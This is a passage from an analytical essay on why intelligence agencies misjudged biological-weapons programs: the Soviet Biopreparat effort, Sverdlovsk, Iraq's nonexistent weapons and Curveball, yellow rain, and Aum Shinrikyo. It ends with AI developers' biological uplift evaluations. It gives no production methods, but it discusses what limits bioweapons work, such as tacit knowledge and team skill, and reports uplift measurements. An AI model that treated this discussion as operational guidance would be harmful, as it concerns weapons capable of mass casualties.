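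This is a nearly pure case of Wohlstetter's problem of signal and noise. The images were not clearly a missed warning, because the analysts of 1980 already knew what they were looking for. A roadblock near a military compound fits several kinds of accident, and a later informant passed on the story that a chemical factory had exploded. Wampler and Blanton call the signs "possibly corroborative", which seems about right. The images made the rumours more believable but would have meant little without them.

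American confidence nevertheless rose quickly. By March 1980 the DIA had written that the evidence pointed strongly to an illegal store of biological agents, and a CIA memorandum from about 1980 called the case circumstantial but "compelling". The wording could be muddled, however. An army paper of October 1981 found "compelling circumstantial evidence" of an active program at Sverdlovsk since at least 1972, then reported an interagency working group's view that such a program was "possible", so an official could have come away with either judgment.

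### The tainted-meat story and Matthew Meselson

In March 1980 the American embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet government to explain the anthrax outbreak. The government replied that people had caught anthrax by eating illegally sold meat from infected animals. The official news agency attacked the American suspicions in an article headed "A Germ of Lying".

The meat story was false but plausible. The region around Sverdlovsk had 35 recorded outbreaks of anthrax in animals between 1956 and 1968. In 1979, veterinarians reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. A Russian-speaking American professor living in the city that April saw nothing unusual.

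These points influenced Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist and long-standing campaigner against biological weapons. The CIA had asked him to examine the evidence in 1980. He noticed that much of it consisted of second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and that it lacked some of the medical findings he would have expected. His distrust probably grew when another American accusation, that Soviet allies had used toxins in South-East Asia, turned out to have no solid basis.

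Meselson met Soviet physicians in Moscow in 1986 and brought several to the United States in April 1988. They gave the first detailed figures for the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, 96 cases and 64 deaths. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988), Meselson called their account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. He also asked how solid the American case could be when most of the evidence remained secret. The following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

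American intelligence officers were not persuaded. Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum to the CIA's deputy director, conceded that the new Soviet account was "plausible" but could not reconcile it with the secret reporting. His best arguments came from the Soviet figures. Two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. Families eat together, so bad meat should have produced clusters at home and made children ill too. An accident that exposed people at or near their work would produce roughly the pattern the Soviets reported. The Soviet side replied that the man of the house got the largest portion of meat.

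In Heuer's terms, most of the evidence the two sides had argued over for eight years fitted both hypotheses. Either could explain the anthrax deaths, the sick livestock and the government's refusal to let investigators into the city. The pattern within households was far more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and anyone who read the Soviet doctors' figures, Meselson included, could have seen it.

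In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian president Boris Yeltsin told President George H. W. Bush that a military accident had caused the outbreak. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk when it happened. Meselson took a team to the city that June and again in August 1993. Preserved tissue showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores. The team interviewed families, mapped where each victim had been and compared the map with wind records. Nearly all the victims had been within a narrow strip running south-east from Compound 19. In November 1994 Meselson published the finding in *Science*, confirming the conclusion he had doubted for more than a decade.

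The Americans had been right about the central question but wrong about much else. A public DIA booklet from 1986 described a probable explosion, cited reports that hundreds had died, and said there might have been 1,000 or more cases. People from the program later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter, and the confirmed deaths number fewer than a hundred. Meselson and American officials continued to disagree about how much anthrax had escaped. The amount matters because Meselson thought it was small enough to have come from defensive research, which the treaty permits.

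Even if the Americans had quickly and fully explained the anthrax leak at Compound 19, they would have learned about only one facility. It belonged to the Ministry of Defence, and they already suspected it. The leak could not have shown them that dozens of civilian institutes in other cities were part of the same program.

### Assessments that were partly right and poorly trusted

American assessments became more accurate during the 1980s. Analysts counted at least seven military facilities in the program and identified the secret interagency council, under the Academy of Sciences, that supervised it. They concluded from Soviet scientific journals that other ministries might be involved and that the Soviet Union was trying to use genetic engineering for weapons. In its 1986 booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, the Defense Intelligence Agency told the public that the Soviets had gone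 far beyond what the treaties allowed.

Wampler and Blanton observe that these claims, which sounded extravagant to many readers, in retrospect understated the problem. The claims covered seven military sites, but the program had 40 to 50 sites in all, and most of the ones missed were civilian institutes.

Douglas MacEachin, who was in charge of arms control at the CIA, later said that the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they too often went beyond the evidence. He was criticizing how the analysts had reached their conclusions, and later confirmation of a conclusion does not make the original reasoning sound. An official in 1986 had no defector to consult, only an accusation about Sverdlovsk that a respected scientist disputed, another about toxins in Asia that was being discredited, and a booklet published by an administration campaigning against Soviet arms control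 violations. Some skepticism was reasonable, but it meant that the sound parts of the assessments lost credibility along with the weak ones.

### Pasechnik and Alibek

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He was the first senior insider to reach the West, and his description of the program disproved British and American officials' assumption that a state with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

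By mid-March 1990 the two governments had jointly demanded that Moscow end the program, and Leitenberg counts up to fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which their leaders, ministers and ambassadors pressed the matter. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that the program existed, but Leitenberg says Politburo papers show with certainty that he knew of it. British and American experts visited a number of Biopreparat sites from January 1991, with mixed results. Unlike in Korea in 1950, leaders acted promptly on the warning, but the warning came some eighteen years after the expansion had begun.

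Ken Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, was the second senior defector and went to the United States in 1992. He had been deputy director of Biopreparat and knew far more about the program as a whole than the first. He recalled that his first questioners mainly wanted numbers and cared less about the advanced weapons research he described. A scientist from the US Army's medical research institute dismissed part of his account as "sheer fantasy". The Americans could not see why any army would want to modify a disease that was already deadly. They began to believe Alibek when a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the meetings.

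Serguei Popov, another scientist from the program, said that American intelligence did not question him until eight years after he arrived, and then asked mainly whether former Soviet institutes might sell their knowledge. Both stories come from the defectors themselves, who had reason to feel neglected, but the stories agree with each other. The American veteran who scoffed was an expert in disease and in medical defence against it, but he seems to have lacked experience of how weapons designers think. Very few Americans had that experience by 1992, because the United States had closed its own program 23 years earlier.

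### What defectors could not know

Some defector claims about the Soviet program are disputed, so believing defectors sooner cannot be the only lesson. Davis states that intercontinental missiles armed with biological warheads were ready for launch before 1985, and Smithson, drawing partly on Alibek, gives a similar account. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union possessed such a warhead. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists notice of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, quotes their conclusion that one widely reported missile system was never completed or tested.

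According to Leitenberg, the delivery systems that the Soviet military did produce could not reach the United States apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China. An American planner who accepted the missile story would have seen a direct threat to American cities rather than a threat mainly to allies.

The two sides disagree partly over how much someone like Alibek could have known. Smithson presents him as one of the few people with access to the entire program. Zilinskas writes that even managers in Biopreparat lacked clearance for high-level decisions, and that what they knew of military plans often came from officers talking at work or in relaxed moments. Both can be true, because a deputy director would know his own institutes at first hand but learn about the armed forces' missiles from other people. His testimony therefore deserves more weight on the institutes than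 on the missiles, even if he is honest about both.

American officials also thought that Alibek exaggerated how much the Soviet Union could produce. Smithson replies that Western visitors to some of the plants were astonished by their capacity. The officials were therefore too sceptical about production, though anyone who accepted everything Alibek said was probably too credulous about the missiles. No general rule about defectors would have separated the true claims from the doubtful ones. Visitors could check the size of a factory, but the claim about missiles still depends on testimony and on documents that Russia has not released.

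### Why the scale stayed hidden

Scholars and former officials offer three main explanations. *Under the Microscope* (Zabrocka 2013), a Stanford University thesis based on declassified American documents, attributes the failure mainly to dual use, which left analysts unable to tell research for weapons from research for health or defence. Zabrocka treats mirror-imaging and low priority as real but secondary causes that resulted from this uncertainty. Davis puts low priority first. Heuer's table can help compare these explanations by showing which of them fits each episode.

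| Episode | Dual use | Mirror-imaging | Low priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about the island in 1965 | No | Yes | No |
| Slow recognition of Sverdlovsk in 1979 | Partly | Partly | Probably |
| Failure to see the size of Biopreparat | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Disbelief towards defectors | No | Yes | Partly |

Dual use best explains why Western intelligence missed the part of the program that contributed most to its scale. A Biopreparat plant that made veterinary products was a real veterinary plant, even if it also did weapons work. Smithson notes that at Stepnogorsk, a huge production site in Kazakhstan, most of the buildings gave no outward sign of their purpose. Zabrocka also argues persuasively that one cause of the failure contributed to another. Managers tend to stop funding a search that never produces an answer, and Lexow and Hoptman described "considerable expenditure of time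 and resources" that yielded almost nothing and was followed by cutbacks.

But dual use cannot explain the doubts about the island, which concerned the layout of buildings that everyone agreed were military. Nor can it explain why analysts underestimated the Soviet program rather than overestimating it. An analyst who is unsure of a laboratory's purpose can just as easily assume the worst, and Koblentz points out in *Living Weapons* that intelligence agencies have both underestimated and overestimated foreign biological programs. Something else must have led analysts to underestimate the Soviet one.

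Mirror-imaging helps explain why Western intelligence missed the scale of the Soviet program. The United States had studied biological weapons and given them up in 1969, so Americans had reason to think the weapons were not worth having, and it was easy to assume that another nuclear power would agree. The Soviets made the corresponding mistake. Davis reports that they refused to believe the United States would be so foolish as to abandon its program. American double agents had encouraged this suspicion for a time, although Leitenberg concludes that their doing so did not affect the Soviet decision to expand.

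Mirror-imaging can be blamed for too much. Analysts have to reason from some example, and when the other side is secretive, their own country's may be the only one they know well. The reviewers' mistake in 1965 was giving so much weight to a mismatch with American practice. They could have treated the lack of a good airstrip as mildly surprising and still ranked the biological explanation above the others, all of which they had already rejected.

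Low priority is the hardest explanation to test. The timing fits, because the program grew fastest in the years when Western agencies were closing their biological weapons desks. But Davis gives no figures for staff or budgets, and more staff might not have helped much. Western intelligence put plenty of effort into its search in the 1950s and was still left in doubt. Extra analysts might have read the images of Sverdlovsk sooner or spent more time on Soviet journals, which did yield useful clues in the 1980s, but they would still have had no source inside Biopreparat.

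Koblentz, by contrast, says that American intelligence on the Soviet program was "better than commonly understood". Much of the record supports him. Analysts had identified the right island before they had a photograph of it, and Sverdlovsk was on their list of suspect cities before the outbreak. Within about a year, they concluded that an airborne release had caused the outbreak, and they kept to that conclusion when a distinguished critic disputed it. Wampler and Blanton also print an unsigned memorandum of September 1992 whose author had spent years collecting accounts from Soviet citizens who had worked in the program. It describes the transfer of weapons research to civilian institutes in the early 1970s and names Biopreparat. The memorandum suggests that fragments of information about the civilian side were available before Pasechnik defected, but it does not show when each account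 arrived, so it cannot prove that the government knew.

His view holds for the existence of the program and, after 1980, for the breach of the treaty, but it is much weaker for the program's size. In the best assessments of the 1980s, analysts named the supervising council and a set of military institutes, and suspected that other ministries were involved. To arrive at a figure of 65,000 people, they would also have needed to know what the staff of several dozen drug, vaccine and veterinary establishments were working on. Some of the staff did not know this themselves, and the first director of one of these establishments to tell a Western government did not arrive in the West until October 1989.

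## Why did the same agencies report Iraqi weapons that did not exist?

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told their government, with high confidence, that Iraq had biological weapons, but it had none. Iraq was a much weaker country than the Soviet Union, whose program the same agencies had underestimated for decades. They overestimated Iraq's program partly because they had once underestimated Iraq too, and feared doing so again.

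Two official inquiries traced the error. For the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), staff interviewed more than 200 people and read the reports behind each judgement. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, followed in 2005. Its chapter on Iraq, the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, is the fullest account of the biological part. (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.)

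### The estimate and what investigators found

In September 2002, senators asked the American intelligence agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgement, on Iraq. The agencies finished it in under three weeks, largely by assembling passages from earlier papers. No outside experts reviewed it. A senior official later told the Senate committee that outside reviewers would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

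In the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002), the declassified summary, analysts wrote that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". They judged that all the main parts of the biological program were active and that most were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. They also reported mobile plants that could make biological agents and evade detection. The State Department's analysts disputed much of the nuclear case in writing, but no agency dissented from the biological section.

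The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, and the Iraq Survey Group searched the country from May 2003 to September 2004 (Duelfer, the group's last leader, in *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*). Its investigators concluded that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its hidden biological weapons soon after the Gulf War, and they found no evidence of plans for a new program after 1996. They also found no mobile plants. Soldiers had captured two trailers that the CIA at first called probable biological plants, but the investigators judged that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen.

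Iraq did keep scientists and dual-use equipment. According to the Arms Control Association, the investigators thought Iraq could have restarted an elementary program within weeks or months, but saw no sign that it intended to. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer told senators he could not completely rule out leftover stocks, though he judged that none existed. The estimate was therefore more accurate about Iraq's capabilities than about the weapons it actually had.

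### Afraid of a second miss

Before the Gulf War, American analysts knew Iraq was working on biological weapons, but they badly underestimated how much it had made and did not know about some of its facilities. They learned the scale only in 1995, when Iraq admitted to United Nations inspectors what it had been hiding. Iraq's nuclear program surprised the agencies even more, because after the war they discovered it was far beyond anything they had assessed.

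American agencies had relied heavily on the weapons inspectors, who left Iraq in 1998. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the United States had no human sources inside Iraq reporting on these weapons after that. Analysts had less information than before and a strong reason to fear the worst. The committee thought that criticism of the agencies for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001 had probably pushed them further toward assuming the worst.

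The WMD Commission considered it reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and failed to account for old stocks, and other countries' intelligence services also believed it was armed. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy the weapons. But the commission objected that a reasonable hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption", after which analysts wanted proof that Iraq did not have weapons, a change visible in their choice of words.

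| Date | What officials wrote or said about Iraq |
|---|---|
| 1999 | It is "probably continuing work to develop and produce" biological agents |
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" that it has produced agents, but "we cannot confirm" this |
| October 2001 | It "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | The director of central intelligence, George Tenet, tells senators that "we know" it has developed mobile production |
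| October 2002 | It "has" biological weapons (high confidence) |

Most of the new evidence behind these changes came from one man.

### Curveball

Curveball, as American officials code-named him, was an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany who told German intelligence officers that he had helped design mobile plants for biological agents. The Germans passed his account to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. (The Senate committee received 112.) The Germans would not let the Americans question him, and the American office that distributed the reports did not try to check who he was. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they had been only a "conduit" and that judging the source was the analysts' job. The analysts could not meet him, so they could judge only whether his story was plausible.

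Curveball's account was plausible because the technical details made sense and satellite images showed buildings where he had said they would be. At a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA officer who dealt with the German service pointed out that the images showed only that Curveball had been to the places, and that he could have taken other details from public sources. A liar who had once worked there would describe the buildings as correctly as an honest engineer, so the images barely changed the odds that Curveball was telling the truth (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The officer lost the argument to an analyst who had studied the reports for longer.

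Some of the other evidence separated the two possibilities better, and it counted against him. Images of one important site showed a wall across the route he said the vehicles used. Analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. The only American official to meet him before the war thought he had a hangover and noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but that the service was still inclined to believe a significant part of his reporting.

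Proof that he was lying came only after the invasion, when investigators could talk to people who had known him. The men he had named as the project's designers did not know who he was. His employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret work began. He said he was present at a fatal accident in 1998, but travel records showed that he was out of the country. When CIA officers questioned him in March 2004, he could not or would not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May. It supposed that he had invented the story to win permanent asylum, and it found no evidence that anyone had put him up to it.

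In the estimate, analysts attributed their claims about the mobile plants to "multiple" sources. Three people besides Curveball had mentioned such plants, in one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts were using it again by July. A second took back his statement in 2003. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that, without Curveball, one could honestly have said only that Iraq had a motive to build mobile plants and was trying to buy suitable parts.

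Curveball's reports of a hidden biological program also helped to change the minds of some chemical weapons analysts who had doubted that Iraq still held large stocks. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* highlighted this commission finding because Curveball had never claimed to know about chemical weapons. A minister reading the estimate would have seen two judgements that seemed to support each other, without knowing that both depended partly on the same man.

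In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council, "There can be no doubt that Saddam Hussein has biological weapons" (quoted in Koblentz). Powell had spent days at the CIA removing doubtful claims from his speech, but nobody told him about the doubts over Curveball. A CIA division chief says he raised them with Tenet and Tenet's deputy, but both men deny it. The WMD Commission could not determine who was right, but it noted that criticism of Curveball became milder as it went up the hierarchy and when people wrote it down.

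### Finding nothing

In 1965 Lexow and Hoptman found little evidence of an advanced Soviet program and concluded that there probably wasn't one. When American analysts found no mobile plants in Iraq in 2002, they concluded instead that Iraq was hiding them well. According to a CIA memorandum for a senior official, years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden".

That inference was sound if the plants existed, but it could not help show that they did. A search that found nothing had to weaken the case for their existence, though only slightly if it had little chance of finding anything, as was often true in both countries. Lexow and Hoptman moved too far towards concluding that no program existed. The Iraq analysts erred in the opposite direction because they had stopped asking whether the program existed.

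The assumption that Iraq had weapons also affected how evidence was collected. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that officers who recruited human sources were told to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, but not whether any existed. Analysts and collectors assumed that sources who denied the program's existence were lying or ignorant. After UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they found no weapons work at a vaccine institute that the estimate had listed as suspect. Analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience.

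Iraq's foreign purchases also show the problem of dual use. The agencies gave the committee 19 reports of attempts to buy biological equipment abroad, only one of which named a buyer connected with biological weapons. Analysts had found it suspicious that Iraq bought such goods through front companies, but Iraq imported ordinary consumer goods this way too, partly to avoid slow UN procedures and partly because officials could take a cut. An indicator that is equally common in legitimate and weapons-related trade cannot help analysts tell them apart. CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts later agreed that every purchase mentioned in the estimate could have been legitimate. They had not told readers of the estimate that most or all of the activity might be ordinary public health work.

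Both inquiries looked for political pressure on the analysts and found no evidence that it had changed their judgements, though many people suspect that the agencies simply supplied the case for war that the White House wanted. Some critics were not satisfied. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) drew attention to a passage at the very end of the commission's chapter on Iraq about two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" over Curveball. That is disturbing, but at least one of them reported those doubts after working in Iraq in the summer and autumn of 2003, so the episode is better evidence of how slowly the CIA admitted its mistake than of how it came to make it. The mistaken assumption also predated the plan to invade, since analysts had begun raising their estimates in 2000.

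### More photographs, more trucks

The chemical weapons assessment is the part of the Iraq case that matters most for indicator lists. In the spring of 2002, analysts studying satellite images began to notice a distinctive tanker truck at ammunition depots. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. At about 11 sites, the trucks appeared with other signs, such as unusual security. Analysts concluded that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. Because there seemed to be so many shipments, they also concluded that Iraq had started making the weapons again.

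The United States started photographing Baghdad and suspected weapons sites more often in March 2002, the same month the new activity seemed to begin. Over 2001 and 2002 it more than doubled its collection of images on Iraqi weapons. Not all the analysts knew this. The WMD Commission concluded that the increase they saw "may have been due, at least in part" to the extra photographs. For example, one of the sites that most impressed analysts was a barracks at Al Musayyib, but American satellites had not regularly photographed it before March 2002, so nobody could know whether the trucks there were new. The Commission did not make the same finding about biological sites.

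Suppose a truck is at a depot one day in ten. If a satellite photographs the depot on 10 days in a month, analysts will see the truck about once, but if it does so on 30 days, they will see it about three times. The count triples even though activity at the depot has not changed.

Dividing sightings by photographs would give 10 per cent in both months, showing no increase. But analysts can do that only if they know how many photographs were taken, including those that showed nothing of interest. The method also fails if the satellite's operators choose days on which they expect something to happen. At a site with no earlier photographs, analysts have nothing to compare the new figure with.

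Any indicator that depends on a count partly reflects how hard people are looking. When a government orders its agencies to look harder at a country, the number of suspicious reports will probably rise even if the threat is constant. Worried officials may then order still more collection. Curveball's hundred reports are a similar case, since their number reflected how often the Germans interviewed him. The commission also criticised the president's daily briefing, in which a steady run of items made claims seem confirmed even when every item came from one source.

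Even a correct count would have been weak evidence, because Iraq also used such trucks to carry water and guard against fires, a hazard at any ammunition depot. After the war, American image analysts used interviews with Al Musayyib's former commanders to re-examine the site and concluded that they had been watching ordinary maintenance and supply work.

Analysts had also built one inference on another without passing on the uncertainty, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence calls "layering". They reasoned that the trucks were a sign of chemical weapons, that so many shipments meant Iraq's forces already had the weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have produced them recently. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of being right if the steps before it were right, the chance that all three were right would be about 51 per cent. Readers of the estimate saw only the last step,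 stated as a firm judgement.

### Yellow rain

An earlier American accusation also went wrong, even though it rested on physical samples, which might seem safer evidence than defectors or photographs. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in South-East Asia. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia, many of them Hmong, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people fell ill and died. An American laboratory had found fungal poisons on vegetation from Cambodia. Washington accused the Soviet Union of supplying the weapon to its allies, an accusation that became known as yellow rain. Wampler and Blanton recount that the Reagan administration presented it alongside the Sverdlovsk outbreak as proof that Moscow was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

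The American case rested on similar stories from many refugees and on tests that officials said had found the poisons in blood and urine from people who reported attacks. Matthew Meselson, who was then also questioning the official account of Sverdlovsk, examined the yellow spots with other scientists and found that they were mostly pollen. The scientists argued that the spots were droppings from wild honeybees, which can fall in showers when a swarm flies over. British government scientists tested samples and did not find the poisons.

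Some American officials replied that the weapon's makers might have added the pollen deliberately. Like the temporary wall in Iraq, that explanation turned evidence against the accusation into support for it. The bee theory explained the spots but not the illnesses. However, disease was common among people fleeing the war, and asking refugees about a yellow poison may prompt them to report one. To judge how strongly a spotted leaf indicated an attack, investigators needed to know how often leaves in the same forests had such spots when there had been no attack.

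The United States has never formally withdrawn the charge. Wampler and Blanton write that it was eventually "found to be unsubstantiated", which is a fair description because the physical evidence, the new and impressive part of the accusation, was too weak to support it. This does not prove that there were no attacks.

### What a lower threshold buys

After the surprises of the early 1990s, American agencies needed less evidence to conclude that Iraq had banned weapons. They had not become better at telling a weapons plant from a vaccine plant, so the lower threshold was bound to produce more false alarms, including the one about Iraq in 2002.

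It would be just as wrong to conclude that the agencies should have kept to their older caution. Although their 1965 reasoning would have led them to the right answer about Iraq in 2002, it would have done so for poor reasons, and their 2002 reasoning would have brought them closer to the truth about the Soviet Union. Two cases cannot show where the threshold should be, but a false accusation can do serious harm, as the one against Iraq did by helping to justify a war.

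The WMD Commission criticised the agencies mainly for concealing how little they knew, and less for suspecting Iraq. Weak evidence can justify searching harder, but it is a poor reason to state that a country has weapons. Analysts could have told ministers in October 2002 that Iraq might have biological weapons, and that nearly all the new evidence came from a man whom no American agency had been allowed to question. Ministers might have gone to war anyway, but they would have known what they were relying on. The false alarm also made later warnings harder to believe, including the correct warning about Ukraine that the French and German governments doubted in 2022.

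## Do indicator lists favour what is easy to measure?

In 2002 American analysts could count tanker trucks at Iraqi depots and add up purchases of laboratory equipment. They most needed to know whether any team of Iraqi scientists was still working on weapons, but they had no comparable way to measure that.

Measurability bias is the habit of giving weight to signs because people can count them, whether or not they are informative. Indicator lists are prone to it because each entry has to be something a collector can recognise and report, which is easy with purchases, buildings and scientific papers. A team that has learned to work well together may matter more to a weapons program than any of these, but a collector would hardly know what to report about it. Even when American officials met Ken Alibek, who had helped to run the Soviet program, they mainly wanted numbers.

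### Skills that leave little trace

The scholars Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have argued for years that favouring what is easy to measure distorts judgements about biological weapons. Analysts tend to treat a weapon as the sum of its ingredients, and to assume that anyone with the equipment, materials and published science will eventually succeed in making one. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared past programs and concluded that expertise and organisation decided how far they got. Scientists had to learn tacit knowledge from colleagues, and they needed managers who kept teams together and let them share what they learned. On this view, the secrecy that hid the Soviet program also slowed it down, because scientists who were not allowed to discuss their work could not easily correct one another.

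Tacit knowledge takes several forms. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) separates muscle memory from expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. A third kind belongs to a group whose members know how to combine their separate skills. An analyst who learns that one experienced scientist has moved to a new institute still knows little about whether the group there has this third kind.

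If Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley are right, counting equipment can make a well-equipped laboratory with a poor team look more dangerous than it is, and a modestly equipped one with an excellent team look less dangerous than it is. But skill is no better than equipment as evidence of intention. Iraq, for example, still had experienced weapons scientists in 2002 but no biological weapons.

Vogel has since applied the argument to software that would help governments watch for violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. President Trump called for an AI system of this kind in 2025. In a commentary for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish research foundation, Vogel accepts that AI could sort through far more papers and records than human analysts can. But it works with what people can put into data, so she thinks it is of little use for judging the tacit side of weapons work and of limited use for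 inferring intent. A government that relied on it would have many more countable signs but no more of those that are hard to count. She wants human experts to work alongside the software. Her distinction may be less firm than she suggests, since software can also read a defector's written account of how a laboratory was run. But somebody still has to obtain the account, which was the hard part in both the Soviet and Iraqi cases.

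### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect whose members released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The sect had also tried and failed to make biological weapons. The main study of that effort is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, led the study. His team interviewed important members of the sect, including some on death row, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats.

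Aum was well placed by the usual measures. It had a great deal of money, bought laboratory equipment, and put a man with graduate training in biology in charge of the work. Yet none of its repeated attempts to use biological weapons over several years is known to have killed anyone. Danzig, as reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), explained that biological work requires a "hands-on feel" that the group lacked. He thought trained people could get further with chemical weapons by following instructions.

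Anyone who had judged Aum's biological program by its money and equipment would have overrated it, but no one in authority was assessing it. Japanese police learned of the biological work only when they investigated the sect after the subway attack, and foreign intelligence services had not been paying attention to it either. A bias toward what is easy to measure can't explain why they missed it, because the money and equipment were easy to measure. The police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation, and no one had thought of a sect as a possible maker of such weapons.

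Aum shows that resources do not always produce a weapon, but it is a poor reason to ignore them. Aum's resources were weak evidence of what the sect could do and somewhat better evidence of what it wanted, since religious groups seldom need such things. An official who dismissed its biological work as incompetent would have been right about that work but surprised by the sarin. Aum is also a single case, and another group with the same money might have chosen its people better or had more luck.

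### OpenAI's early warning system

AI developers have built a different sort of indicator, the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do rather than tracking a government or group. The result helps them decide whether the model needs more safeguards. In biology, they usually measure uplift, the ability a person gains from the model compared with other resources such as the internet.

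In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of large language models (LLMs), *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Participants wrote answers to questions about creating a biological threat, and graders marked them out of ten. On average, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those with the internet alone, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone could easily have produced it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, describes the result as "at most mild uplift". (CBRN stands for chemical, biological,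 radiological and nuclear.) A similar exercise by the research institute RAND, with 15 small teams, also found no significant difference.

OpenAI chose to test written answers, which are safe and cheap to assess. Graders can mark one in minutes, and nobody has to handle microbes. The company acknowledged that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, so even a large rise in scores would not have shown how many participants could have acted on their answers.

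Two years later the models were much better and developers drew different conclusions from their tests, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94 per cent of specialists on questions about laboratory problems in virology. In a trial by Anthropic, people who planned with its Claude Opus 4 model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI took similar precautions with models it released that year, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that they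 were needed. Google DeepMind added protections after one of its own tests set off an early-warning alert.

In 2024 a developer could release a model on the grounds that tests had found no danger, but by 2025 several developers were adding safeguards because tests had not shown their models to be safe. American analysts shifted the burden of proof similarly over Iraq, with bad results, but a false alarm about a model does far less harm. It mainly affects scientists whose legitimate questions the model refuses to answer, and the developer can reduce that harm later by adjusting the filters.

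Bengio and colleagues could not say whether the tests as a whole make the risk look larger or smaller than it is. Testing people on real weapons work might break national laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Developers also publish their results in varying detail and withhold some altogether.

Developers have kept adding tests since then, and most of them still take place on a computer. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several from OpenAI's safety document of November 2026. In one, the model predicts the outcome of 21 unpublished experiments, and in another it carries out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from the same month, introduces 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental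 data. (A wet lab is one where people handle real biological samples.) These tests come closer to daily laboratory work than an exam does, but none of them assesses a person doing the work by hand.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, a research nonprofit called Active Site tested how well 153 people with little or no laboratory experience could do hands-on work in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The tasks used harmless materials and modelled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual biological safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

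In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely with AI) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

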